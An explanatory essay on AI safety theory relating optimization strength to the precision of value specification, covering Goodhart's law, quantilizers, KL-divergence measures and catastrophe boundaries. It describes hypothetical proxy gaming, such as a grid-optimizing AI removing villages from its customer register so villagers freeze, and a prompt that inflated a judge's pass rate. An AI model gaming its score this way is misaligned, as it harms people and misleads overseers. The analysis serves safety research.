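# How the Value Knowledge Needed for Safety Grows with an AI's Optimization Strength

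## Catastrophe boundaries and the strength of a search

An AI that acts in the world needs some knowledge of what people care about, at least enough to avoid outcomes they would regard as disasters. Writers on AI safety disagree about how much a safe system needs to know, and part of the disagreement concerns how hard the system searches for plans that score well. A rough account of what to avoid may be enough for a system that does about what a competent person would do, but a system that searches billions of plans for the best score may need a far more exact account.

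In a hypothetical case, the operator of a national power grid tells an AI to cut outages without causing a disaster. The operator measures outages in minutes of lost supply per customer per year, and defines a disaster as either killing large numbers of people or taking control of the grid away from the operator's staff.

Suppose first that the AI is an imitator, trained on decades of engineers' plans to write the sort of plan an engineer would write. It might propose trimming the trees along a line, burying a cable, or keeping a spare transformer in a depot that never had one. Some of its plans are bad, and a few would waste a great deal of money. Hardly any would kill thousands of people, because engineers don't write such plans and the AI copies engineers. The list has little to do with this, so the operator could have forgotten half of it and might never have noticed.

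Now the operator gives the same instruction and the same list to a system that generates an enormous variety of plans, predicts the outage minutes for each, and carries out the plan with the lowest figure. Tree trimming is unlikely to score best. The score counts minutes per customer, so removing the villages at the end of long, fragile lines from the customer register may beat any plan that repairs the lines. In winter some of the villagers freeze to death, a few in each village over several weeks. Whether that counts as killing people in large numbers depends on how the clause is worded.

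The operator's list is a thin catastrophe boundary, a short or approximate description of the outcomes the AI must never bring about, with no further account of what is good. The outage figure is a proxy, the score that the system pursues in place of true value. True value is what the operator and its customers care about, whether or not anyone can write it down. A rich value target would be a much longer description of what people value, detailed enough to rank most outcomes. It would place repairing the village lines above deleting the villages, and specify how much either is worth in higher bills. The base distribution is the spread of plans produced without selection by score, which here means the plans that engineers write. The imitator draws one plan from the base distribution and stops. The searching system is a maximizer, since it picks the plan with the best proxy score. MIRI's *New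 paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a similar example of a maximizer that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

### How much a wish must contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argues that only a rich value target is adequate. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) he imagines someone in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. This person has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The pump does not take instructions in English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

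The pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. If the user presses it, the pump almost certainly resets. This catastrophe boundary is about as short as one can be, because it excludes whatever upsets the user enough to press the button. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button, and the pump treats that future as good.

Yudkowsky argues that each patch closes one route and leaves the others open, so the list of patches grows into a table of the wisher's judgements on every possible course of events. A list of forbidden events would also leave out the wisher's graded preferences. It is worse for the mother to come out badly burned than unharmed, and saving her at the cost of the family dog is acceptable, though a pity. Nobody can tell in advance which of these preferences will matter for the path the pump selects. He concludes, "There is no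 safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that this morality has a finite description, but he expects it to be long. In a note of May 2024 he added that the argument concerns what a powerful AI would have to want, and does not claim that such an AI would fail to understand or predict human values.

Yudkowsky did not apply this to every genie. He distinguished genies that can safely be told to do what the wisher should wish for, genies for which no wish is safe, and genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. The opposing position builds on the third kind and holds that a weaker search needs a less exact target. Yudkowsky himself wrote much of its early literature.

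*Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an advanced AI that carries out orders of limited scope. An adequate description of "cure cancer", one that rules out killing the patients and other side effects, might be simpler than a complete description of everything of value. The article describes the gain as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the discussion below it, Yudkowsky gave better than even odds that an AI that keeps its side effects small and checks large ones with its users is a lot easier to build than one that decides for itself what is good in the long run. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that this design avoids the need to predict human judgements, but he thought the predictions could be fairly crude. For example, he argued that judging whether an instruction would lead to the user's death is not subtle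 and doesn't require full coverage of human value. He thought a classifier could catch most instructions to which a person would vigorously object, provided that nothing optimizes the plans to get past the classifier.

That proviso leads to the other version, which limits the search itself. Mild optimization is any design that deliberately limits how hard a system optimizes. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates it with an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car pink and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Suppose the designers also give the AI a measure of its side effects, and the measure has a subtle flaw. An AI that drives the measure as close to zero as it can will tend to find the flaw, while one that settles for a fairly low figure is less likely to. The same page advises designers to still make every part as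 sound as they can and to treat mildness as a fallback.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) separates the problem of specifying the right kind of objective from that of designing systems that avoid unintended harm even when the objective does not quite match the designers' intentions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) puts the hope behind the second problem more bluntly: estimation errors and misspecification open a gap between what developers intend and what a model learns, but the risk is contained if optimization is limited. This goes further than Arbital, which claims only that limited optimization puts less pressure on a flaw. The difference matters to the grid operator, who would like to know whether a mild search makes the short list safe or only safer.

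Both sides expect trouble from a maximizer with a short list because of extremal Goodhart, a failure in which a proxy that tracks true value on ordinary plans stops tracking it on extreme ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that an error that appears small on tested examples may be much larger on the policies that optimization reaches. The two sides disagree about whether a search can be weak enough to leave a rough boundary intact and still strong enough to be worth running. Settling this requires a way to measure the strength of a search.

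### Measures of optimization strength

Optimization strength is how far selection on the proxy score moves a system's choices from the plans it would otherwise produce. The oldest measure, from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), divides the number of possible outcomes by the number at least as good as the one achieved, ranked by the system's own preferences, and takes the base-two logarithm of the result. Each bit of optimization therefore halves the set of candidates. Picking the best of 1,024 plans takes 10 bits, because ten halvings of 1,024 leave one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes, which takes 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good. *How to measure optimisation power* calculates 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result, then raises the question of what exactly a million random tries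 would be.

To measure the strength of a search, we add up the probability that the base distribution gives to outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, rather than counting those outcomes. If one in 1,024 engineers' plans would cut outages at least as much as the AI's plan, the AI has exerted 10 bits of optimization relative to engineers. Relative to random strings of text, even an ordinary tree-trimming plan would take an enormous number of bits, so a figure in bits means little without a stated base distribution.

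A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed, ranks the base distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The choice of q sets its strength at log₂(1/q) bits. At q = 1 the strength is 0 bits and the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. The strength rises to about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 10 bits at q = 1/1,024. Taylor proved that the expected harm from using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from using the base distribution. This guarantee is the reason for picking at random instead of taking the best plan.

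KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is more general. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it applies to any method of selection, whether or not the method has a cutoff. Write γ(x) for the probability of plan x under the base distribution and p(x) for its probability after selection. Then

KL(p‖γ) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/γ(x)).

In words, one asks of each plan how many times more likely selection has made it, takes the logarithm, and averages over the plans that the system now picks. Base-two logarithms give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, at about 1.44 bits to the nat. For a quantilizer the sum is easy. Every plan in the top fraction has become exactly 1/q times as likely, so p(x)/γ(x) = 1/q there, and plans outside it contribute nothing. The average of a constant is the constant, and the divergence is log(1/q),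 the same figure as before. (If a single plan straddles the cutoff, the quantilizer takes only part of its probability and the figure comes out slightly lower.)

Engineers who work with language models more often use best-of-n sampling: draw n outputs from the base model, score them all, and keep the best. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest score. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ over these ranks, and putting that into the definition gives

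KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

in nats. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) has the proof, and also shows that the winner outscores a fresh draw from the base model with probability n/(n + 1). The formula is exact when no two draws coincide in rank. Language models come very close to that, because any particular response is so improbable. With a small stock of possible outputs the true divergence is lower, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) supplies estimators for it.

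| n | Quantilizer with q = 1/n (bits) | Best-of-n (bits) | Best-of-n beats a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 94% |
| 128 | 7 | 5.57 | 99.2% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.56 | 99.9% |

Best-of-n is the weaker method in each row because its pick can fall outside the top 1/n of the base distribution. The best of 1,024 draws lands in the top 1/1,024 only about 63 per cent of the time, whereas the quantilizer always does. The win rate in the last column barely changes after the first few dozen draws, while the divergence keeps rising with log n, so a team that watched only the win rate would hardly notice how much further it was pushing the model.

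KL divergence is not symmetric, so from here on it means the divergence of the selected distribution from the base. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists bounds for both directions. For the best of 1,024, the KL divergence is 5.9 nats, and the reverse divergence, of the base from the selected distribution, is about 1,016 nats. For a quantilizer, the reverse divergence is infinite because it gives no probability to most of the plans in the base.

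A designer can also control strength by having the system maximize its average score minus a penalty weight λ times its KL divergence from the base. The best solution multiplies each plan's base probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this kind of reweighting. Suppose one grid plan in 1,024 scores 1 and the rest score 0. At λ = 1, the good plan's weight rises by a factor of 2.7, and the system picks it about once in 380 tries, at a divergence of only 0.001 bits. At λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the system picks the good plan 96 per cent of the time, at a divergence of 9.3 bits.

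If every score is multiplied by ten, however, λ = 1 also produces 9.3 bits. The penalty weight therefore determines the strength of a search only when the scale of the scores is fixed, and two teams that report the same λ may be running searches of very different strengths. λ also does not always mean a penalty weight. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), it stands for the optimization pressure, so lowering it tightens the constraint, whereas lowering a penalty weight loosens it.

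### Strength and capability

None of these figures measures how intelligent a system is. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, and in the comments on his 2008 essay he declined to equate it with a number of bits in any one domain. A simple program that tries a million random switch settings in a grid simulator and keeps the best exerts about 20 bits of optimization relative to random settings, but it can do nothing else. An imitator trained on the best engineers exerts zero bits relative to those engineers, yet it could run the grid better than most utilities.

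A more capable model can also have a better base distribution, so that the same few bits of optimization start from better plans, and it may reach a given quantile with less computing. A designer could therefore hope to get more useful work from a system by improving what it imitates, without strengthening its search. This hope makes mild optimization look practical, but it depends heavily on the base distribution. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought constructing the correct default distribution was basically the whole problem.

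A search that stays close to the base model can also be dangerous. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses KL divergence from a base model as a common measure for training, best-of-n selection and changes to a model's instructions, but warns against ranking methods by it. A large divergence may be in directions where the score remains accurate, while a small one can make an already common exploit much more likely. If one in eight of an engineer's plans misreports outages, and those plans get the best scores, a search of 3 bits is enough to produce nothing else. Wahi also reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate for a system's stated reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The prompt had adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

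## Why a harder search finds what the boundary leaves out

Wahi's revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate without changing the underlying work. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote of monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this collapse can happen, and all four could cause problems for a grid operator who ranks plans by forecast outage minutes.

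Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Forecasts err in both directions, so the plan with the best forecast is probably one whose forecast erred on the bright side, and it will tend to deliver less than the figure suggested. Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the measure directly. Well-run grids get few complaints, but an operator who closes the complaints line gets few complaints without running the grid any better. Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with other aims, such as a contractor who learns that the operator pays by the outage figure and stops reporting short outages. (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measures how learned scores fail under optimization, leaves this variant out because its models were too weak for such strategies.)

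Extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy on extreme plans, matters most for a catastrophe boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who permits only states of the world that score at least a threshold c. As c rises, the permitted states become more unusual, and the old relationship between score and goal may not hold among them. They identify two ways this relationship can fail.

A harder search can exploit an oversimplified fit. Suppose customers lose 60 minutes of power a year, engineers' plans save up to 5 of them, and saving x minutes is really worth x − x²/50. The squared term is there because the first minutes come from trimming trees and the later ones from measures that hurt somebody, such as refusing to connect new homes. Within the engineers' range that term is at most 0.5, so an analyst who has only their plans will sensibly fit a straight line and score each minute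 at 1. Saving 25 minutes then scores 25 but is worth 12.5, which is the most any plan is worth. Saving 50 scores 50 and is worth nothing. A maximizer picks the plan that saves all 60, which scores 60 and is worth −12.

The other is a change of regime, in which the analyst has the right relationship for the observed range but a different one holds beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. On the grid, fewer outage minutes mean more homes with power as long as the customer register stays fixed, but that relationship no longer holds once a plan can edit the register. More data on ordinary plans would improve the oversimplified fit, because the squared term already affects those plans. It would not help with the register, because no engineer's plan has ever changed it.

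*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. In the regressional case, someone who knows how noisy a forecast is can use Bayes' rule to discount it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. It does not affect typical outputs and appears when a search moves beyond them. This connects extremal Goodhart to optimization strength but does not show how much goes wrong at a given strength. Two mathematical models address that question, one in which the score omits things and one in which it contains errors.

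### Features missing from the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a proxy that is accurate about every feature it includes. They describe the state of the world with L numbers, one for each feature people care about, and true value rises with every feature. Resources are finite, so a cost function, which also rises with every feature, rules out some states. Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The designers give the AI a proxy that depends on fewer than L features and rises with each of those. The AI then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

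Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its floor there. Suppose one were still above its floor. The AI could lower it a little without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy does mention. That would raise the proxy, so the final state could not have been the maximum.

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, x and y. For the grid, let x be the reliability of supply for the average customer and y the quality of supply to remote villages. True value is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the last. The best state within this limit puts both features at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Now suppose the proxy is x alone and the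 grid starts at x = y = 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resource.

| State | x (mentioned) | y (unmentioned) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources spent on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| y cut by one | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| y cut by two | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step is an improvement, and an operator who stopped there would think the proxy was good. After that, each unit taken from the villages raises x by less than the one before, but a maximizer takes even the last unit, which raises x by only 0.08.

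How bad the end state is depends on y's floor. If y could fall to −10, x would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, while true value would fall from 4.25 to −5.68. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows more generally that for any incomplete proxy, any feature it omits, and any level of true value, however low, maximizing the proxy ends below that level if the feature's floor is low enough. The theorem holds exactly when, for every level of true value, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set, a condition called compactness. Loosely, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either infeasible or bad.

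They illustrate the model with a content recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four features may sum to at most 100. An even split gives each feature 5, for a total true value of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, maximizing it puts about 7.07 on each and 0 on the other two, which lowers the total to 14.1. In their simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever pair of features the proxy contains.

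One of Neth's two objections to compactness is that it does not establish that anyone ends up worse off than they began. If the grid starts at x = y = 2, with a true value of 4, maximizing x raises the true value only to 4.25. The floor under y stops the trade before it does net harm, and the theorem guarantees a loss only when some floor is low enough.

Compactness also rules out any true value with a lower limit. If nothing can be worse than −100, say, then every state the cost function allows is worth at least −100. The cost function lets features fall without limit, so this set of states is unbounded. Neth's counterexample passes x + y through an S-shaped function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. States keep the same order, and the maximizer ends in the same corner and still misses the best state, yet compactness fails. The objection matters particularly for catastrophes. Someone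 who thinks nothing could be worse than human extinction has a true value with a lower limit, so the second theorem does not apply to their values.

Neth replaces it with two weaker conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true value has at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. By the first theorem, a maximizer of the proxy then never reaches the best state. Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. A maximizer of the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for any starting point, because y is 3.32 in the best state. Actual Balance holds from x = y = 3 but fails from x = y = 2.

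These conditions also assume less about true value than compactness does. Compactness requires some kind of numerical scale, while Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only a specification of which states are best. Neth does use a numerical scale to measure how much is lost by not knowing the true value. In the example, the best state is 2.40 better than the one the proxy leads to, so learning the true value and maximizing it is worthwhile if the learning uses up no more than 2.40 of that value. Maximizing the proxy lowers true value by 1.75 if the grid starts at x = y = 3 and raises it by 0.25 if the grid starts at x = y = 2. The same incomplete proxy can therefore be worth using in a badly run grid and harmful in a well-run one.

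Actual Balance is plausible for villages that currently have power. It is less clear that the first theorem describes a real grid, because it requires every feature to compete for the same resources. If the colour of the depot doors has no effect on the resources available for other features, a maximizer has no reason to change it. Neth adds that events outside the AI's control might keep it from pushing features to their floors, although he thinks it unwise to count on this. The model also contains no uncertainty and no base distribution, so it has no measure of optimization strength in bits. It describes where the process ends but not how fast it gets there, and Neth is explicit that his own results concern the long run. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) remarks that earlier work on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, does not address which models would be informative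 about extinction.

### A boundary as a set of floors

A thin catastrophe boundary fits naturally into this model. Neither Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nor Neth includes one, so what follows is an interpretation of their model, not a theorem they proved. The operator's list forbids killing large numbers of people and taking control from the staff. Each entry raises the minimum value of one feature from the lowest that nature allows to one that the operator chooses. The proxy still depends only on x.

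We now add a third feature z, the degree to which staff keep control of the grid, and change the resource limit to 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 20. True value is x + y + z. Both y and z can fall to −10, a level that represents catastrophe.

| What the maximizer has | x | y | z | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 4.32 | −10 | −10 | −15.68 |
| Proxy and a floor of 2 under y | 4.00 | 2 | −10 | −4.00 |
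| Proxy and floors of 2 under y and z | 3.58 | 2 | 2 | 7.58 |
| Rich value target | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 8.21 |

With both floors in place, the maximizer gets 7.58 out of a possible 8.21, although nobody has told it how much villages or staff control are worth. This is the best case for a thin boundary. Even under a full maximizer, two numbers achieve almost as much as a complete account of value would. If one floor is missing, the result is a catastrophe, and the other floor does nothing to prevent it.

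A feature needs a floor if its natural minimum would be a catastrophe and lowering it frees something that can be used to raise the score. If z could fall only to 0, for example, it would not need one, because the maximizer with a single floor under y would reach 5.91, which is disappointing but survivable. The list of floors can therefore be much shorter than a full account of human values, since it leaves out everything that people would merely regret losing. But it must include every feature that needs a floor. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, any one unmentioned feature can do the damage even when the other floors are held fixed, so a floor under 99 features out of 100 offers no protection if the hundredth can fall far enough.

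The longer the list of dangerous features, the harder it is for the operator to remember them all. If the operator has a 99 per cent chance of remembering each feature, independently, the chance of remembering them all is 61 per cent for 50 features and 13 per cent for 200. Real omissions probably aren't independent, because people tend to forget whole categories at once. This makes a complete list more likely than these figures suggest, but it also means that an incomplete list tends to omit more features.

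The floors also have to be in the right place. By the first theorem, the maximizer leaves every unmentioned feature exactly on its floor, so a floor that the operator meant as a last resort becomes the normal level, for all the listed features at once. A week with reduced hospital power may be tolerable, and so may a week with reduced water pumping, but a permanent combination of the two may not be. The operator also has to measure a feature to set a floor under it, so the floor is itself a proxy with its own omissions. For example, if the rule is that no registered customer may lose power for more than a day, removing the villages from the register satisfies it.

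A floor under human control may be able to replace many others. If staff really keep the power to halt the system, they can step in when a feature that nobody listed starts to fall, so the list of other floors can be shorter. But Neth's doubts about such arrangements apply here. People may not be able to tell whether true value is falling, since it depends on things they can't measure, and the harm may show up late. A floor under control therefore protects best against slow and visible losses.

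The maximizer gains very little from the worst of what it does, which the table does not show. When only y has a floor, lowering z from −5 to −10 raises x by less than 0.003. Almost any tendency to skip such small gains would leave z well above −10, but the omitted-feature model cannot represent a search that stops before reaching the maximum.

### Errors in the score

Suppose plans are drawn from a base distribution, and each has a true value V and a score M = V + E, where E is an error. As with a quantilizer, selecting harder means keeping a smaller top fraction q of plans, ranked by M. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find that the effect of shrinking q on V depends on how often very large errors occur.

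Suppose first that V and E are independent and follow Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and variances a and b. Plans that score m then have an average true value of a/(a + b) times m. If the variances are equal, half of any high score is error on average.

| Selection (bits) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 4.77 | 2.39 |
| 20 | 7.01 | 3.51 |

These figures assume both variances are 1. Harder selection always helps here, but each unit of score is worth only half a unit of true value, and each bit adds less than the one before. The first ten bits add 2.39 units of true value, and the next ten add 1.12. This is only regressional Goodhart, so a maximizer with such a proxy would achieve less than its score suggests but would never harm its owners.

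Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If V and E have covariance c, the average true value at high thresholds becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times m, provided that true value varies more than the error. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, each unit of score corresponds to an average of 0.67 units of true value when c = 0, 0.62 when c = 0.3 and 0.78 when c = −0.3. They call the Gaussian case benign. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and true value among the plans above it falls to zero, because their scores lie close together, but their average true value keeps growing.

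A very high score is weaker evidence that a plan is good when the scoring errors have a heavy tail. Wealth has a heavy tail, since plenty of people are ten times as rich as the average, while height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall. If errors are distributed like height, a plan with a very high score is most likely fairly good, with a fairly large error in its favor. If errors are distributed like wealth and true value is not, the plan is most likely ordinary, with an enormous error in its favor.

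El-Mhamdi and Hoang begin with an intermediate case. True value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution, so errors above a threshold exceed it by the same amount on average, however high the threshold is. If the error averages 0.1, selecting the top tenth of plans, which takes 3.3 bits of optimization, raises average true value from 0.5 to 0.9. Further selection neither raises nor lowers it.

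If the error follows a power law, so that large values become rarer only as a fixed power of their size, further selection undoes the gain. Suppose true value has the same spread, and the error is at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability (0.1/x)³. An error ten times as large is then a thousand times as rare. For thresholds m of 1.1 or more, the average true value of the plans that pass is m/(2m − 1).

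| Score required | Selection (bits) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 4.3 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 0.53 |

Average true value peaks at about 0.92, near 4 bits of selection, then falls back towards the average for unselected plans while scores keep rising. This happens because a worthless plan needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and when errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the more it tends to overshoot. Among plans that pass a threshold of 3, those with a true value of 0 have an average score of 4.5, while those with a true value of 1 average 4. Within the selected group, a higher score is therefore a sign of a worse plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart, to distinguish it from weak Goodhart, where selection merely stops helping.

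They suggest a rule of thumb based on this case. If r is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true value, selecting a fraction of plans much smaller than r can backfire. The correlation between score and true value over all plans is 1/√(1 + r²), so a correlation of 0.9 allows selection of roughly the top half, and a correlation of 0.99 allows selection of the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Extending the rule to 10 bits, or the top 1 in 1,024, gives a correlation of about 0.9999995. For each additional bit, the gap between the correlation and 1 has to shrink by a factor of four.

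The constant in this rule is rough. For the proxy in the table, which has a correlation of 0.958, the rule allows selection down to the top 30 per cent, but true value improves until about the top 8 per cent. Correcting the constant would not change the factor of four per bit, which is the closest this literature comes to a figure for how much accuracy stronger optimization requires. The rule applies only when errors have a power-law tail and true value has an upper limit. With Gaussian errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the score still ranks the selected plans usefully up to about 0.72/r² bits. For a correlation of 0.995, that is 72 bits, compared with 3.3 bits under the rule of thumb for heavy tails.

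True value can also have a heavy tail. If its tail is heavier than the error's, the highest scores belong to the best plans, and the correlation among selected plans approaches 1. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, selection eventually does harm, though perhaps much later. In one simulation, where r is 1/256, the harm begins at around 22 bits. A power-law error of the same relative size, combined with a true value between 0 and 1, can do harm from about 8 bits.

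In all of these cases with independent errors, even the strongest selection yields plans that are no worse on average than unselected ones. A catastrophe requires errors that depend on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so routine checks of average accuracy would not reveal a problem. But the tail of the error gets heavier as plans get worse, so selecting harder on the score drives average true value down without limit.

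Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example, in which true value averages 1, cannot fall below 0, and tends to be small where the error is large. Among plans that score above m, average true value approaches (h/m)ᵏ⁻¹, where h is the smallest possible error and k is larger for lighter tails. With h = 1 and k = 3, plans that score above 10 have an average true value of about 0.01. They find it notable that average true value declines faster when the tail is lighter. This difference disappears when selection is measured in bits, because the share of plans that score above m is also about (h/m)ᵏ⁻¹. Each further bit of selection therefore halves the average true value, whatever k is.

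A search can end in catastrophe even when the dependence is less contrived and the tails are not heavy. Suppose the scores of ordinary grid plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One plan in a million is catastrophic. The scores of catastrophic plans are no higher on average but are spread three times as widely, because the forecaster was never tested on plans like them.

| Score required | Selection (bits) | Share of selected plans that are catastrophic |
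|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 14% |
| 6 | 25.3 | 96% |

With a thin boundary that misses 1 per cent of catastrophic plans, the catastrophic share falls to 19 per cent at a required score of 6, but it is 99 per cent at a score of 7. The boundary means the search needs about eight more bits of optimization to reach the same catastrophic share. A search finds the plans the boundary leaves out because people often haven't tested the score on plans they didn't think to exclude, and untested scores are the most likely to be wildly high.

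El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose users' tastes drift towards whatever it shows them. Its designers choose among 100,000 candidate algorithms, using a measure that gives the users' original taste ten times its real weight. This measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the real goal. The algorithm that does best on the measure scores about 61,100 on it but 986 on the real goal, while the best candidate for the real goal scores about 56,500 on that goal. The errors in this simulation look heavy-tailed, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings may often produce such errors. They say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

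*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and treats the harmful regime as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Optimization avoids that regime only if the error has a thinner tail than true value, which the paper considers unlikely because the error can grow along every dimension the proxy leaves unconstrained. Since nobody can write true value down mathematically, nobody can measure the error's tail or find in advance the point at which optimization begins to do harm. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping early.

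The argument is weak where it moves from not knowing the tail of the error distribution to assuming that the tail is heavy. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, mostly with independent errors, and nearly all of them describe the limit of infinitely strong selection. A system that exerts 10 bits may be far from that limit, as the simulation with damage at 22 bits illustrates. Not knowing the tail is still a good reason to limit the search. A thousand engineers' plans will contain few or no errors from the far tail, so two proxies can look equally good on those plans when one is safe to 72 bits and the other only to 3. But an operator can't work out from those plans where to set the limit.

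## How a cap on search lowers the precision a boundary needs

An operator who can't see the far tail of the proxy's errors can still limit the harm those errors do. The guarantee for the quantilizer, which Taylor described in a 2016 paper, assumes that plans from the base distribution do little harm on average, but it assumes nothing about that tail.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

The quantilizer adds up the plans' base probabilities, from the highest-scoring plan down, until the total reaches q. If the last plan would push the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. The quantilizer then discards the lower-ranked plans, divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they sum to one, and uses them to draw one plan at random.

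*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a small example. A language model can produce three outputs, A and B with probability 0.49 each and C with probability 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The proxy gives some weight to a spurious feature that is strongest in C, and it scores A at 0.62, B at 0.48 and C at 0.64. The worst output therefore has the highest score by a narrow margin, but the model rarely produces it. The table shows what quantilizers of different strengths would do with these numbers.

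| q | Selection (bits) | Chance of picking C | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 40% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 5.6 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

One bit of selection removes B and improves the result. By 4.3 bits the result is worse than with no selection, although the average score is still rising slowly. *Embedded Agency* warns of this, describing q as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

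In every row, C is exactly 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. No plan can do worse than that, which is the key to Taylor's guarantee. As before, γ(x) is the base probability of plan x. Write Q(x) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. A plan that the quantilizer keeps whole has Q(x) = γ(x)/q, a plan that it cuts has less, and a plan that it discards has zero. So for every plan,

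Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be the harm that plan x does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(x)c(x).

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the right side is 1/q times the expected harm from the base distribution. Multiplying by c(x) preserves the inequality only because c(x) is never negative.

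Nobody has to know the harm function, because the quantilizer doesn't use it and the inequality holds for every harm function, including those nobody has thought of. The designer only has to believe that the base distribution does little harm.

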